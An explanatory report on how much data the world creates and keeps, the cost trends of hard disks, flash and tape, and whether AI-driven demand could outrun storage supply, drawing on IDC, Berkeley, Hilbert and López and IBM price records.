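# Data growth, storage costs and whether AI demand could outrun storage capacity

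## Data, storage and what a shortage would mean

Data storage is the recording of information on a physical medium for a computer to read later. Almost all of it uses hard disks, flash memory chips or magnetic tape, and a small number of companies make nearly all of these products. For decades these companies fitted more bits onto each device every year, and the cost of keeping a terabyte fell so steadily that most users could ignore it. The fall slowed after about 2010. In 2025 and 2026, demand from artificial intelligence (AI) and limited factory output pushed prices up sharply. The best-known figures on "data growth" are a poor guide to whether supply can keep up with AI, because they mostly count data that nobody meant to keep.

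### Units

A byte is eight bits, enough for one letter of English text, and each larger unit is a thousand times the one before it. The first four rows below give everyday sizes from *The Diverse and Exploding Digital Universe* (Gantz, Chute and colleagues, 2008), a white paper by the market research firm IDC. The last two rows come from division, using a 30-terabyte hard disk of the kind data centres now buy.

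| Unit | Size | Roughly equal to |
|---|---|---|
| Megabyte (MB) | a million bytes | one compressed photograph from a 2008 camera |
| Gigabyte (GB) | 1,000 MB | a fifth of a film on DVD |
| Terabyte (TB) | 1,000 GB | an archived master copy of one digital film |
| Petabyte (PB) | 1,000 TB | the stored scans of a large hospital in 2008 |
| Exabyte (EB) | 1,000 PB | 33,000 hard disks of 30 TB |
| Zettabyte (ZB) | 1,000 EB | 33 million hard disks of 30 TB |

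*The Digitization of the World* (Reinsel, Gantz and Rydning, 2018), a later IDC paper sponsored by the disk maker Seagate, illustrates the top of the scale with a download time. At 25 megabits a second, then the average American connection speed, one person would need 1.8 billion years to download 175 zettabytes. A single zettabyte would take about ten million years.

### Disk, flash and tape

A hard disk stores data by magnetising tiny patches on a spinning platter. Fetching data means moving an arm that carries a head across the surface, then waiting for the right patch to come round. At 7,200 turns a minute, one turn takes about eight milliseconds, so disks take milliseconds to respond. Makers have raised the capacity of disks much more than their speed. Meta's *A case for QLC SSDs in the data center* (2025) points out that the bandwidth available per terabyte has been dropping as a result.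 At 250 megabytes a second, reading a full 10 TB disk takes about 11 hours, while a full 30 TB disk takes about 33.

NAND flash, the memory in phones and solid-state drives (SSDs), has no moving parts. Each cell traps a small electric charge behind an insulating layer, and the chip reads the cell by testing how that charge affects a transistor. A cell with eight distinguishable charge levels holds three bits (called TLC), and one with sixteen holds four (QLC). More levels make each bit cheaper, but the cell becomes slower to write and wears out sooner. A flash drive typically returns data in about a tenth of a millisecond, perhaps a hundred times faster than a hard disk.

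Tape stores data magnetically, as disk does, but the magnetic layer is on a long plastic ribbon inside a cartridge, and the heads are in a separate tape drive. A robot has to fetch the cartridge and the drive has to wind to the right place, so the first byte often takes a minute or more to arrive. After that, a tape drive reads sequential data faster than an ordinary hard disk because 32 heads work in parallel, according to Lauhoff and Shahidi (2026) in *Data Storage Trends*, a talk from IBM's tape business. *To Store or To Regenerate?* (2026), a cost model for AI-generated content, gives a speed of 400 megabytes a second for the newest generation, LTO-10. A drive that spends half its time writing at that speed stores about 6.3 petabytes a year, so filling an exabyte of tape within a year would take about 160 drives.

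The three media also differ greatly in cost. For 2025, Lauhoff and Shahidi put a terabyte at about $66 to $70 on flash, $15 on disk and $2 on tape. The disk and flash figures are averages, calculated by dividing makers' total revenue by total capacity shipped, and the flash figure covers every chip sold, including those in phones. The tape figure is the lowest web price for a cartridge, assumes that the data compress well, and leaves out the drives and the robot. *To Store or To Regenerate?* found a launch-era retail price for LTO-10 cartridges of about $10 a terabyte without compression. Prices have also changed since 2025. Western Digital's *Why the Cloud Still Runs on Spinning Disks*, a disk maker's own case for disks, gives early 2026 prices of about $583 a terabyte for a large SSD and $22 for a large disk.

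Data centres respond to these differences by tiering, which means putting each piece of data on the cheapest medium that is fast enough for it. Suppose a company holds one exabyte and its programs constantly use 5% of that. At 2025 average prices, putting everything on flash would cost about $70 million, while using flash for the busy 5% and disk for the rest would cost just under $18 million. Google Cloud says its own storage system keeps the busiest data on SSDs and spreads the rest across all its devices; using SSDs alone would still cost substantially more. Meta says disks remain the usual choice because they use less power as well as cost less. Data centres keep rarely read data, such as backups and archives, on tape.

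A data centre can therefore run short of speed while it still has plenty of room. Engineers at Meta (2025) told a storage conference that "we end up buying storage for I/O", meaning the rate at which data can move in and out. Sales figures include the terabytes bought for this reason, although the buyer did not need the space.

### Four quantities

Much of the confusion about storage comes from mixing up four quantities, all of which people report in exabytes or zettabytes.

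Data created is by far the largest quantity. Reinsel and colleagues give IDC's definition as all new data captured, created or replicated in a year. Most of the total is replication. IDC estimated in 2020 that there were about nine copied or consumed bytes for each original one. The total also includes a lot of data that exists only briefly. IDC's *The Digital Universe in 2020* (2012) lists unrecorded phone calls, television watched but not saved, and packets held temporarily in routers.

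Data retained is the part of the data created in a year that somebody still has at the end of that year. IDC's *Data Creation and Replication Will Grow at a Faster Rate* estimates that under 2% of the data created in 2020 was retained.

The installed base is all the storage capacity in service at a given time, full or empty. IDC divides it into capacity in use and capacity still available.

Shipments are the new capacity that makers deliver in a year. They are easier to count than the other three, since companies report what they sell, but they overstate growth in the installed base because they don't subtract the capacity that is retired. If a cloud company starts the year with 100 exabytes, receives 30 and scraps 10, its installed base grows by only 20.

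Far more data can be created than is retained. Suppose a streaming service keeps a film as a 5-gigabyte file and ten million people watch it. Each viewing sends a new copy over the network, and IDC counts each copy, so the film adds 50 petabytes to data created. The viewers' devices overwrite those copies almost as soon as they have shown them. At the end of the year, only the studio's master, the service's own file and a few duplicates on servers near the audience remain. If the master takes up a terabyte, these files total a little over a terabyte and use a small part of a single 30 TB disk, whereas 50 petabytes would fill almost 1,700 of them. If the audience doubles, data created rises by another 50 petabytes, but data retained may not change at all.

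What counts as data created is also partly a matter of choice. Gantz and colleagues put the world's total for 2007 at 281 exabytes. They also noted that one experiment at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva that was about to open, would take in 40 terabytes a second. Over 100 days of running, that comes to more than 300 exabytes, nearly all of which the experiment would discard immediately. Whether that stream is counted could therefore change the world total by roughly a factor of two, with hardly any effect on the number of disks anyone had to buy.

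### Why data created can exceed capacity without a shortage

Stored data can never exceed installed capacity, because every stored byte occupies space on a physical device. If space becomes scarce, people delete data sooner, compress it further, record less, or pay more for extra storage.

The amount of data created can exceed the space available to store it, and a well-known kind of chart plots one against the other. In an early version, Gantz and colleagues compared the 281 exabytes created in 2007 with the 264 exabytes of space available on all media, and forecast that by 2011 almost half of the digital universe would lack "a permanent home". EMC, a storage company that sponsored the paper, continued to publish such comparisons for years. EMC (2010) said that the world was creating 35% more information than it had capacity to store. EMC's *Digital Universe Invaded By Sensors* (2014) reported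 that the available space could hold 33% of the digital universe in 2013 and forecast that it would hold less than 15% by 2020.

The chart compares the amount of data created in a year with the amount of storage available, but the same storage can be reused many times. A security camera that fills and overwrites a one-terabyte recorder every week creates 52 terabytes a year, so the chart would show a shortfall of 51 terabytes even though the recorder is big enough. IDC and EMC knew this. Gantz and colleagues agreed that much of the digital universe is transient, and EMC noted after its 2014 figures that most of the world's data "requires no storage". Their remaining argument was that, for the first time, the world could not store everything even if it wanted to, which is true, but hardly anyone wants to.

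A better version of the claim counts only the data worth keeping. Seagate, drawing on IDC, once projected that about 13 of the 44 zettabytes generated in 2020 would be worth storing and that capacity would fall at least 6 zettabytes short. The blog post *Betteridge's Law Violation* (2018) raised what seems to be the decisive objection, that the projection ignores price. People store data when they expect it to be worth more than the cost of keeping it, so they keep less when storage costs more. On this view, the 6-zettabyte gap is only the difference between what data centres would keep if storage were free and what they will keep when they have to pay, and a similar gap exists for anything that costs money.

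Even if the objection holds, some organisations may want to keep more data than they do now. According to IDC's 2021 forecast, many believe their older data hold untapped value, but the cost of storage stops them from keeping data longer. If so, they would store more if storage were cheaper. But the size of that unmet demand depends on the price, and it can't be checked from a storage gap stated only in zettabytes.

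### Three meanings of "outpacing"

The claim that AI demand outpaces storage can mean at least three testable things. Later sections explain which of these each body of evidence bears on.

(a) *Orders exceed output at current prices.* Buyers willing to pay the going rate cannot get delivery. The signs are long lead times and rationing by makers. *Seagate to start qualifying record-setting 50TB HDDs in 2027* (Shilov, 2026) reported that Seagate had sold out of most of its drives through 2028. This suggests a shortage, but not conclusively, because customers with long-term supply agreements (contracts that reserve output years ahead) may be getting every drive they asked for. Evidence that makers had refused or cut customers' orders would be stronger.

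(b) *Cost per terabyte rises for years instead of falling.* Neither a slower fall nor a single year of rising prices would meet this test. TechNews' *AI 加持、通用型缺貨 HDD 價格連 5 季上漲、漲幅擴大* (2026), a Taiwanese report based on the Japanese newspaper Nikkei, described five straight quarters of rising contract prices for hard disks, which is early evidence of such a rise. IDC's *Enterprise Storage Systems Market Insights* forecasts high prices until at least late 2027 and then, from 2028, new factory capacity that levels prices off without lowering them. Flat prices would not strictly meet the test, but they would still hurt buyers who had planned on further declines. Disk cost per terabyte fell by about 13% a year from 2012 to 2025 on Lauhoff and Shahidi's figures, so if prices stayed flat, a buyer who had budgeted for three more such years would face a bill about 50% higher than planned.

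(c) *Lack of storage limits what AI developers can build.* This is the strongest meaning and the hardest to observe. The evidence would be a developer that trained on less data, delayed a model or left processors idle for lack of storage. Meta's engineers came fairly close to describing this in 2025, when they said that storage demand from generative AI was unpredictable and that exabyte-scale clusters were still often low on space, though being low on space is less serious than having to abandon a project. The type of storage also matters. A model's KV cache (the intermediate results it keeps for text it has already read) needs fast storage, so spare tape would not help.

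A shortage can occur in one of these senses and not in another. If makers raised prices quickly enough, the queues in (a) would shrink and the shortage would appear entirely as (b), whereas long contracts that hold prices down would make the queues grow. Both (a) and (b) could also be true while (c) is false. At the 2025 average price, an exabyte of disk costs around $15 million, which a large AI company can pay more easily than a university archive can, so other buyers would go short instead. TechNews described a similar situation in June 2026, reporting that disk makers were serving data centres first and that ordinary drives had become scarce.

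In all three cases, the cause may also be something other than AI. Floods in Thailand in 2011 knocked out much of the world's disk production and nearly doubled prices without any surge in demand. TechNews attributed the 2026 price increases to strong orders from Chinese PC makers as well as to AI. A queue or a price rise therefore shows that storage is scarce, but working out how much of the scarcity comes from AI requires separate evidence about who is buying and how much the factories can make.

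## Counts of how much data is created and kept

Nobody can measure the world's data directly. Researchers estimate it by counting devices, or the disks, tapes and paper that people buy, and multiplying by assumptions about how people use them. The totals are useful as orders of magnitude. Estimates of growth rates and of the share of new data that people keep are less reliable, because both depend heavily on what researchers count.

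### University counts

Lyman and Varian (2000), at the University of California, Berkeley, estimated how much storage it would take to keep everything the world produces in a year. They looked up how much paper, film, optical disc and magnetic storage was produced around 1999, estimated how much original content each medium held, and converted the totals into terabytes. For their upper estimate, 2.1 exabytes, they used published data with little adjustment. For their lower estimate, 0.6 exabytes, they tried to exclude duplicates and allow for compression. Disks in personal computers account for about half of the gap. Lyman and Varian put these at 766,000 terabytes in the upper estimate but 7,660 in the lower, because they thought little of the data on a typical PC was unique.

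Lyman and Varian also led a follow-up at SIMS, their school at Berkeley. *How Much Information? 2003* (2003) estimated that people stored about 5 exabytes of new information in 2002, 92% of it on magnetic media, and that the amount stored annually had grown by about 30% a year since 1999. It also estimated that phone calls, broadcasts and internet traffic carried almost 18 exabytes of new information, three and a half times as much as people stored.

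The researchers seem to have confused bits with bytes in that last comparison. Phone calls account for 17.3 of the 18 exabytes. For fixed lines, the researchers multiplied 3,785 billion minutes by 64 kilobits a second and got 15 exabytes, but the product is about 14.5 exabits, or 1.8 exabytes. The figure for mobile calls has the same problem. With both corrected, the flows come to about 2.8 exabytes, roughly half of what people stored.

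In *The World's Technological Capacity to Store, Communicate, and Compute Information*, published in *Science*, Hilbert and López (2011) instead measured how much all the storage in existence could hold. They covered 60 technologies for storing, sending and processing information, from books and vinyl records to hard disks, and multiplied the number of devices by the performance of each. They found that storage capacity had grown by 23% a year since 1986, to about 290 exabytes in 2007. Hilbert and López (2012) revised these figures slightly in *How to Measure the World's Technological Capacity to Communicate, Store, and Compute*, to 2.6 exabytes in 1986 and 309 in 2007, or growth of 25% a year.

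Hilbert and López adjusted these exabyte figures for compression. They illustrate this with one megabyte of disk space that holds video. The best format in common use in 2007 compressed video to a sixtieth of its original size. In their example nobody compressed video in 1986, so a megabyte of disk then held only as much video as 0.017 megabytes would in 2007. The same megabyte counts as 0.33 in 1993, 0.45 in 2000 and 1 in 2007. The adjustment makes sense for measuring how much information the world can hold, but it means that part of the 25% growth came from better software, and the number of terabytes people bought may have grown more slowly.

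IDC's estimate of 281 exabytes for 2007 is close to Hilbert and López's 290 only by coincidence. IDC counted uncompressed data created during the year, while Hilbert and López counted compressed capacity in service.

*Information Quantity* (Hilbert, 2017) extended the series to 4.6 zettabytes in 2014, which implies growth of 47% a year after 2007. This seems high, because Reinsel and colleagues report that makers shipped only 6.9 zettabytes on all media in the 20 years to 2017. For Hilbert's figure to be right, two-thirds of that would have had to be in use by 2014, and the compression adjustment should have made his figure smaller than the raw capacity.

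### How IDC builds its two series

Most figures in circulation today come from IDC. Its Global DataSphere estimates data created, and its Global StorageSphere estimates the installed base.

To estimate the DataSphere, IDC starts with the number of devices in use that create or capture content. Reinsel and colleagues describe more than 70 categories of device, including surveillance cameras, medical scanners, televisions, PCs, phones and petrol pumps. IDC estimates the number of devices in each category by region and industry. It then estimates how much data each kind of device creates or captures in a year, and how much of that data people copy or consume. IDC multiplies these figures together for each kind of device and adds up the results to get the DataSphere.

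A single assumption can greatly change the total. Reinsel and colleagues estimated that a self-driving car can create over 3 terabytes of data an hour. At that rate, a million cars each driven two hours a day would add about 2.2 zettabytes a year to the DataSphere, although their owners might keep almost none of it.

IDC bases its StorageSphere estimates on storage sales. StorageNewsletter's *Storage Capacity More Than Doubling WW by 2023 at 12ZB* summarises the first StorageSphere report. IDC adds up the new capacity that organisations and consumers have deployed over several years across six types of media, subtracts the capacity of failed and retired devices, and estimates how much of the remainder holds data.

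Retirements are the uncertain part of estimating the installed base. Suppose makers ship 2 zettabytes of storage this year and shipments have grown by 20% every year. The installed base is 7.2 zettabytes if every device lasts five years and 8.7 zettabytes, about a fifth more, if every device lasts seven. Service life matters even more in a shortage, when owners have a reason to keep old drives running.

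Even "capacity" has more than one meaning. In a separate estimate for enterprise storage, Monroe (2025) counts hard disks at their raw capacity but assumes that data on tape is compressed by a factor of 2.5. An archive with one raw exabyte of each would therefore appear to have 71% of its capacity on tape.

### The latest figures

IDC sells its forecasts, so outsiders mostly see the numbers that IDC's staff or customers choose to quote. The most recent ones are these.

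| Quantity | 2025 | 2029 (forecast) | Who gives the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data created | about 218 ZB | about 539 ZB | Larini (2026), in *Flying Blind in a 17 PB/s Data Storm* |
| Storage capacity | a little over 10 ZB | nearly 20 ZB | Kaese, in *Storage Trends & Outlook 2026* |
| Share of capacity in use | no public figure | no public figure | |

IDC's chief executive, Lorenzo Larini, gave the rates per second as 6.9 petabytes in 2025 and 17.1 in 2029. Multiplying them by the number of seconds in a year gives the totals above, which grow by about 25% a year. Larini says only one byte in ten is original content, so original data came to around 22 zettabytes in 2025.

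The capacity figure is less certain. Rainer Kaese of the disk maker Toshiba cites IDC's StorageSphere forecast but uses the terms "storage requirements" and "capacity needed", which could mean either the installed base or the data stored on it. IDC's *Worldwide Enterprise Global StorageSphere by Vertical Industry Forecast, 2022-2026* gives an installed base of 7.9 zettabytes in 2021. If Kaese means the installed base, it grew by only 6 or 7% a year from 2021 to 2025, and IDC expects growth to speed up to about 18% a year. If Kaese means stored data, the installed base must be larger than 10 zettabytes, since some space is always empty.

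The share of storage capacity in use would settle this and show how much more data the world could store before it needs new drives. IDC's *Worldwide Global StorageSphere Forecast, 2025–2029* (2025) has a chapter on this share, but the public summary doesn't include a figure. Hilbert and López had no reliable statistics on how full the world's disks were, so they reported only how much the disks could hold.

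### What share of new data is kept

Statista puts the data created in 2020 at 64.2 zettabytes, so IDC's retained share of under 2% is at most about 1.3 zettabytes. Most of the data created was copies. If a tenth was original, people kept up to 20% of the original data. The true share is lower because some of what they kept was backups and other copies.

Other counts give very different shares. The last column below comes from dividing the published figures.

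| What the share compares | Year | Share |
|---|---|---|
| New stored information with all new information, stored or sent (SIMS) | 2002 | 23% |
| The same, with phone calls corrected | 2002 | 66% |
| Storage capacity with all information sent (Hilbert and López) | 2007 | 16% |
| Storage capacity with what TVs and radios could receive if left on all day | 2007 | 2% |
| Data retained with data created, including copies (Statista) | 2020 | 2% |
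| Data retained with original data only | 2020 | up to 20% |
| Storage capacity with data created (Larini and Kaese) | 2025 | about 5% |

Several of these percentages divide capacity built up over many years by a single year's data, so they are not retention rates. Readers can't tell from a percentage alone whether it is a retention rate.

The trend in storage capacity as a share of data can also differ between counts. Hilbert and López found that capacity rose from less than 1% of the information sent in 1986 to 16% in 2007, because most of that information was television, and broadcasting grew by only about 7% a year. On the forecasts above, capacity falls from about 5% of IDC's data created in 2025 to under 4% in 2029.

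The familiar estimate that 2% of new data is saved is probably out of date. IDC estimated that people saved 1 to 2% of the data created in 2018, or 330 to 660 exabytes. According to StorageNewsletter, suppliers added more than 700 exabytes of capacity that year, enough to hold it. But 2% of the 218 zettabytes created in 2025 would be 4.4 zettabytes, around two-fifths of a 10-zettabyte installed base.

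The forecasts imply a lower share. If annual data creation grows steadily to 539 zettabytes, the world will create nearly 1,600 zettabytes from 2026 to 2029. Over the same period it will add just under 10 zettabytes of storage capacity, or about 0.6% of the data created. The retained share could be somewhat higher, because new data can also replace old data that people delete.

### What happens when the definition changes

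Suppose the amount of data grows by 20% a year, and a researcher starts counting a new kind of device that adds a quarter to the total. If the researcher also recalculates earlier years to include the device, the whole series moves up and the growth rate stays at about 20%. If they don't, growth in that one year appears to be 50%.

The Berkeley study's 2002 total of 5.4 exabytes included 1.3 exabytes on MiniDV camcorder tapes, minidiscs and flash memory, which the researchers had not counted for 1999. Without these, the total rose from 3.2 exabytes in 1999 to 4.1 in 2002, or about 9% a year. This understates the real growth a little, because some people who bought MiniDV cameras had previously used videotape, which the 1999 count included.

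Even with the new media included, a rise from 3.2 to 5.4 exabytes over three years is growth of 19% a year. It would be 30% only if the two counts were two years apart. The 3.2 figure was itself a revision of Lyman and Varian's first upper estimate for 1999, which was 2.1 exabytes. Measuring from that estimate gives growth of 37% a year. The two studies can therefore support annual growth rates anywhere from 9% to 37%.

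IDC's series are harder to check. In 2018, IDC defined the DataSphere as data that people capture, create or replicate, and IDC (2025) adds data they consume. This may be only a change of wording, since the 2018 method already calculated consumption. IDC publishes a taxonomy for each series with a section on that year's changes, and its storage taxonomy now has a heading for generative and agentic AI. A single-user copy costs $7,500, so most people who quote the totals have probably never seen what changed.

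This makes it risky to combine figures from different editions. Going from Reinsel and colleagues' 33 zettabytes for 2018 to Statista's 64.2 for 2020 implies growth of 39% a year, while the 2018 forecast implied 27%. Statista attributes the unexpected growth to people working, studying and watching more at home during the COVID-19 pandemic. That is plausible, but we can't tell from the two figures alone whether IDC also changed how it counted.

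Device forecasts also depend on what is counted. Reinsel and colleagues expected over 150 billion connected devices by 2025, creating more than 90 zettabytes of data. IDC later forecast 55.9 billion devices and 79.4 zettabytes, and explained that the device count would still exceed 150 billion if it included RFID tags, the small radio labels used to track goods.

### Who paid, and what the counts leave out

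Companies that sell storage or computers paid for much of this work. EMC funded Lyman and Varian's first study, and Microsoft, Intel, Hewlett-Packard and EMC funded the second. Seagate sponsored Reinsel and colleagues' paper, part of a series called "Data Age 2025". Reinsel and colleagues acknowledge the commercial interest, writing that the amount of data created "is, of course, the target for the storage industry". Hilbert and López thank a United Nations commission for its support, although they too relied on trade sources for the number of disks.

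The sponsored totals are not necessarily wrong. The Berkeley researchers published low estimates beside their high ones and marked their most doubtful assumptions with question marks. Sponsorship may have had more effect on which quantity became well known than on the estimates themselves, since the sponsors publicised the amount of data created much more than the amount kept.

A count of bytes also doesn't measure the data's value. The Berkeley researchers estimated that all the new books in the world in a year, scanned as images, would take up 39 terabytes, which would fit on two modern hard disks. They estimated that photographs on film would take up 375,000 terabytes, but needing nearly ten thousand times as much space doesn't mean the photographs were worth that many times more.

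Duplication is a harder problem. The 2003 study's lower estimate for hard disks is about a fifth of its upper one, mainly because it adjusts for copies. Excluding copies is right for measuring how much the world knows. But a copy takes up as much space as an original unless software detects and removes it, so a forecast of demand for drives has to include most copies.

The counts also don't include prices, so they can't show how much of the data people would pay to keep. This matters especially for AI. Larini expects a billion AI agents to bring an "exponential increase" in data generated, but IDC also notes that much of the data from generative AI is "ephemeral, cached, or selectively retained".

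IDC no longer expects storage to grow in step with data. Adam Wright, who manages research for both series, said in June 2025 that data generation was still accelerating but that capacity expansion was marked by "uncertainty and restraint". He attributed this to supply pressures, changing business priorities and tighter operating constraints.

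## Price records for disk, flash and tape

Hard disk storage cost an average of $272 a terabyte in 2008 and $100 in 2010, according to *NAND, HDD and Tape Storage Technology Trends* (Lauhoff and Decad, 2024), an earlier edition of IBM's yearly talk. The average took another fifteen years to reach $15. The main price records all show disk prices falling more slowly from around 2010, but they show different rates of decline since then, mostly because they track different prices.

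### Kryder's law

Kryder's law is named after Mark Kryder, a former chief technology officer of Seagate. In the mid-2000s he observed that the areal density of disks (bits per unit of surface) was growing faster than Moore's law, the steady doubling of transistors on a chip. Sources differ on the rate. *The Economics of Long-Term Digital Storage* (Rosenthal, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2012) gives a doubling of density about every two years. *Future Web Growth and its Consequences for Web Search Architectures* (2013) gives a doubling of capacity every year, but finds that the capacity of ordinary disks had doubled about every 18 months for thirty years.

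Kryder's law describes growth in density, which is easy to convert incorrectly into a fall in cost. The industry's roadmap used to be based on density growing by 40% a year, as was Kryder's 2009 forecast, and Rosenthal and colleagues treat this as a 40% yearly fall in cost per bit. But if a disk holds 40% more for the same money, each bit costs only 29% less. For the cost to fall by 40%, the disk would have to hold 67% more. Over ten years, a 29% yearly fall makes storage about 30 times cheaper, while a 40% fall makes it 165 times cheaper.

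Density is also only one influence on price. David Rosenthal, that paper's lead author, wrote in *BIts per square inch vs. Dollars per GB* (2012) that density explained about three-quarters of the fall in disk prices over the previous two decades. He suggested that larger production runs, better manufacturing and thinner profit margins explained the rest, and thought all three trends had reversed. But Lauhoff and Shahidi report that the cost of a terabyte fell by 13% a year from 2012 to 2025, while density grew by 8.5% a year, enough to cut the cost by only about 8% a year. Part of the difference probably comes from fitting more platters into each drive, which spreads the cost of the motor and casing over more terabytes.

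### The slowdown around 2010

The longest record of disk prices is a list by John McCallum that starts in 1956. McCallum says it generally shows "the lowest priced disk drives for which I found prices". Several well-known charts use this list, so their agreement is not independent evidence. Our World in Data's *Historical price of disk drives* (2024) converts the prices to constant 2020 dollars. Stanford's *Memory Prices* leaves them unadjusted and extends the list beyond 2024 with the cheapest new consumer drive that Amazon itself sells each month. Adjusting for inflation matters more now that prices fall slowly. With 2.5% inflation, a 9% fall in the unadjusted price is an 11% fall in real terms.

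AI Impacts' *Costs of information storage* used McCallum's list and a similar one by Matt Komorowski. Both showed storage prices falling tenfold every 4.6 years up to 2015, or about 39% a year. However, prices had barely fallen since 2011.

Floods in Thailand explain some of that pause, but they came only in October 2011. In *patting myself on back* (2017), Rosenthal describes a review of disk prices by Preeti Gupta, of the University of California, Santa Cruz, which dated the slowdown to 2010. Lauhoff and Decad also show no fall in the average price between 2010 and 2011. Particle physicists' purchase records are consistent with this date but add little support for it. *Snowmass 2013 Computing Frontier Storage and Data Management* (2013), part of a planning exercise for American particle physics, plotted how much disk capacity a million dollars had bought over three decades. That capacity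 had doubled roughly every 1.3 years, but the data "do not exclude a marked slow down" from about 2010. The number of disk accesses a million dollars bought had hardly changed in two decades, so buyers who needed speed had gained much less than those who needed space.

The gap between actual disk prices and the old trend depends on which version of Kryder's law is used. Rosenthal and Gupta estimated that disk cost over seven times as much in 2014 as it would have if the law had continued from 2010. Lauhoff and Decad put the average 2014 price at $61 a terabyte. If prices had fallen by 40% a year from $100 in 2010, they would have reached $13, so the actual price was a little under five times the trend price. At 29% a year, they would have reached $25, and the actual price was about 2.4 times that.

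### Why estimates since 2010 differ

Backblaze's *Hard Drive Cost Per Gigabyte* gives the prices that the storage company paid for about 265,000 drives, bought in bulk and often on contract. Prices fell from $114 a terabyte in 2009 to $14.40 in November 2022. Backblaze describes this as a fall of 0.52% a month, and the fall since 2017 as "over 9% per year", but it seems to have divided the total percentage fall by the number of months or years. The compound rate of decline is about 14% a year for the whole period and 13 to 15% since 2017.

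*To Store or To Regenerate?* also gives a price decline of about 9% a year, but its figure is a compound rate. Consumer disk prices fell from $46 a terabyte in 2010 to $14.40 in 2022. The table compares these records, using compound rates calculated from the published prices.

| Record | Price it follows | Period | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | cheapest listed storage | 1955–2015 | 39% |
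| Lauhoff and Decad | average of all disks sold | 2008–2010 | 39% |
| Lauhoff and Decad | average of all disks sold | 2010–2022 | 14% |
| Backblaze | one company's bulk purchases | 2009–2022 | 14% |
| *To Store or To Regenerate?* | consumer disks | 2010–2022 | 9% |

Between 2010 and 2022, the industry average price fell much faster than the consumer price. The average was more than twice the consumer price in 2010, but the two were only about a dollar apart by 2022. A change in product mix probably explains most of this. Dividing Lauhoff and Decad's totals by the number of drives gives an average drive of half a terabyte costing $51 in 2010, and one of seven terabytes costing $109 in 2022.

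Small drives cost more per terabyte because every drive needs a motor, a casing and electronics, whatever its capacity. Suppose small drives cost $100 a terabyte and large ones $40. If each kind makes up half of the capacity sold, the average is $70. If large drives grow to 90% of capacity sold, the average drops to $46, even though neither price has changed. The industry average therefore overstates the savings of a buyer who was already choosing the cheapest large drives in 2010. For that buyer, 9% is probably the better estimate.

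### Disk, flash and tape on one scale

The IBM talks are the most useful record for comparing disk, flash and tape. The figures below are in dollars per terabyte. Those up to 2023 come from Lauhoff and Decad, and the rest come from the 2025 and 2026 talks by Lauhoff and Shahidi.

| Year | Flash | Disk | Tape, compressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 3,333 | 272 | 36 |
| 2010 | 1,770 | 100 | 18 |
| 2012 | 780 | 100 | 12 |
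| 2016 | 320 | 39 | 6.5 |
| 2020 | 129 | 19 | 3.4 |
| 2023 | 50 | 16 | 1.9 |
| 2024 | 75 | 16 | 2 |
| 2025 | about 70 | 15 | 2 |
| Yearly change, 2012–2025 | −17% | −13% | −14% |

The disk and flash columns show revenue divided by capacity shipped, while the tape column shows the price of the cheapest cartridge and assumes compression. This difference favours tape, which IBM sells. The underlying totals imply a compression factor of 2.5, so tape's $2 a terabyte becomes about $5 for data that don't compress, such as already compressed video.

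Tape price trends also depend on whether a series follows one generation of cartridge as it ages or compares new generations. *To Store or To Regenerate?* compares new generations by uncompressed capacity. A terabyte cost $46.90 on LTO-6 in 2013, $15.70 on LTO-8 in 2017, $11.30 on LTO-9 in 2021 and $10.40 on LTO-10 in 2025. The price therefore fell by 24% a year, then 8%, then 2%. IBM's 2025 figure is for LTO-9, which was four years old by then and had become much cheaper. Tape buyers can still save by waiting for a generation to get cheaper, but a new generation now costs only slightly less per terabyte at launch than the previous one did at its launch.

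The average rates also cover periods of faster and slower decline. Disk prices fell by about 19% a year from 2012 to 2020, but by only 4% a year from 2020 to 2025. Disks had nearly stopped getting cheaper even before the price rises of 2025 and 2026 took full effect. Test (b) in the first section requires years of rising prices, so this slowdown does not meet it.

Flash prices are more volatile. The average fell by 47% in 2023 and then rose by 50% in 2024. In IBM's talk with data through 2023, the long-run decline was 22% a year since 2012, but in the next year's talk, which included 2024, it was 18%. Because one more year of data can change the rate this much, it is not precise enough for a long-range budget.

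Price differences between media have narrowed less than many people expected. Flash cost about 18 times as much as disk in 2010, eight times in 2012, three times in 2023 and nearly five times in 2025. Disk has cost roughly seven or eight times as much as tape since 2012, though the ratio has fluctuated. Rosenthal, in *Library of Congress Storage Architecture Meeting 2026* (2026), calls the change since 2010 very gradual and warns that the March 2026 meeting was too early to capture AI's full effect on prices.

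### What falling prices do to makers' revenue

Revenue is price multiplied by quantity. If the capacity shipped grows by a fraction *g* in a year and the price per terabyte falls by a fraction *d*, then

new revenue = old revenue × (1 + *g*) × (1 − *d*).

Lauhoff and Shahidi report that disk shipments grew by 12% a year from 2012 to 2025 and flash shipments by 32%. Multiplying shipment growth by the annual price change gives 1.12 × 0.87 = 0.97 for disk, so revenue shrank by about 3% a year, and 1.32 × 0.83 = 1.10 for flash, so revenue grew by about 10% a year. Disk revenue fell from $37.5 billion in 2012 to about $25 billion in 2025, while flash revenue rose from $22 billion to about $70 billion.

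Given these figures, disk makers had little reason to build factories. With prices falling by 13% a year, they had to ship 15% more capacity each year to keep revenue level, but shipped only 12% more. They could also ship more capacity with fewer drives. Lauhoff and Decad count 577 million drives in 2012 and 122 million in 2023, while total capacity more than doubled. A maker in that position would be more likely to close a production line than open one, leaving it less room to expand if demand suddenly grew. It could still be profitable despite shrinking revenue if its costs fell faster than its prices.

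The long average also masks a sharp reversal in disk revenue, which fell to about $13 billion in 2023, then nearly doubled in two years as shipments doubled and the price barely changed. That gives disk makers a much stronger reason to expand, but two good years after a slump are weak grounds for an investment that takes many years to pay off.

Flash makers' shipments were growing fast enough to justify new factories, but their revenue was unstable. It fell from $69 billion in 2021 to $39 billion in 2023, although they shipped about 30% more capacity. A company that opened a factory in 2021 because of that year's prices would have been earning much less from it than expected by 2023.

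Disk makers can expand without rising prices. If AI pushed growth in disk shipments to 30% a year while prices kept falling by 13% a year, revenue would still grow by 13% a year. But makers need confidence that demand will last, which may be why they value long-term supply agreements.

### What a fitted cost curve can predict

The simplest forecast assumes that prices will keep falling at the recent rate. In 2002, *Petabyte Scale Data Mining*, a paper about astronomical data, noted that disk cost about $2,000 a terabyte and was halving in price every year. If the trend held, a petabyte would fall from $2 million to about $32,000 in six years. In 2009 Backblaze was paying the equivalent of $114,000 a petabyte, so the price had fallen by about a third each year instead of a half. Backblaze made a more modest forecast in late 2022, expecting an ordinary retail price of $10 a terabyte by mid-2025.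 That required a fall of about 13% a year, in line with the decline in the prices it had been paying. *To Store or To Regenerate?* puts the 2025 price at $20 a terabyte.

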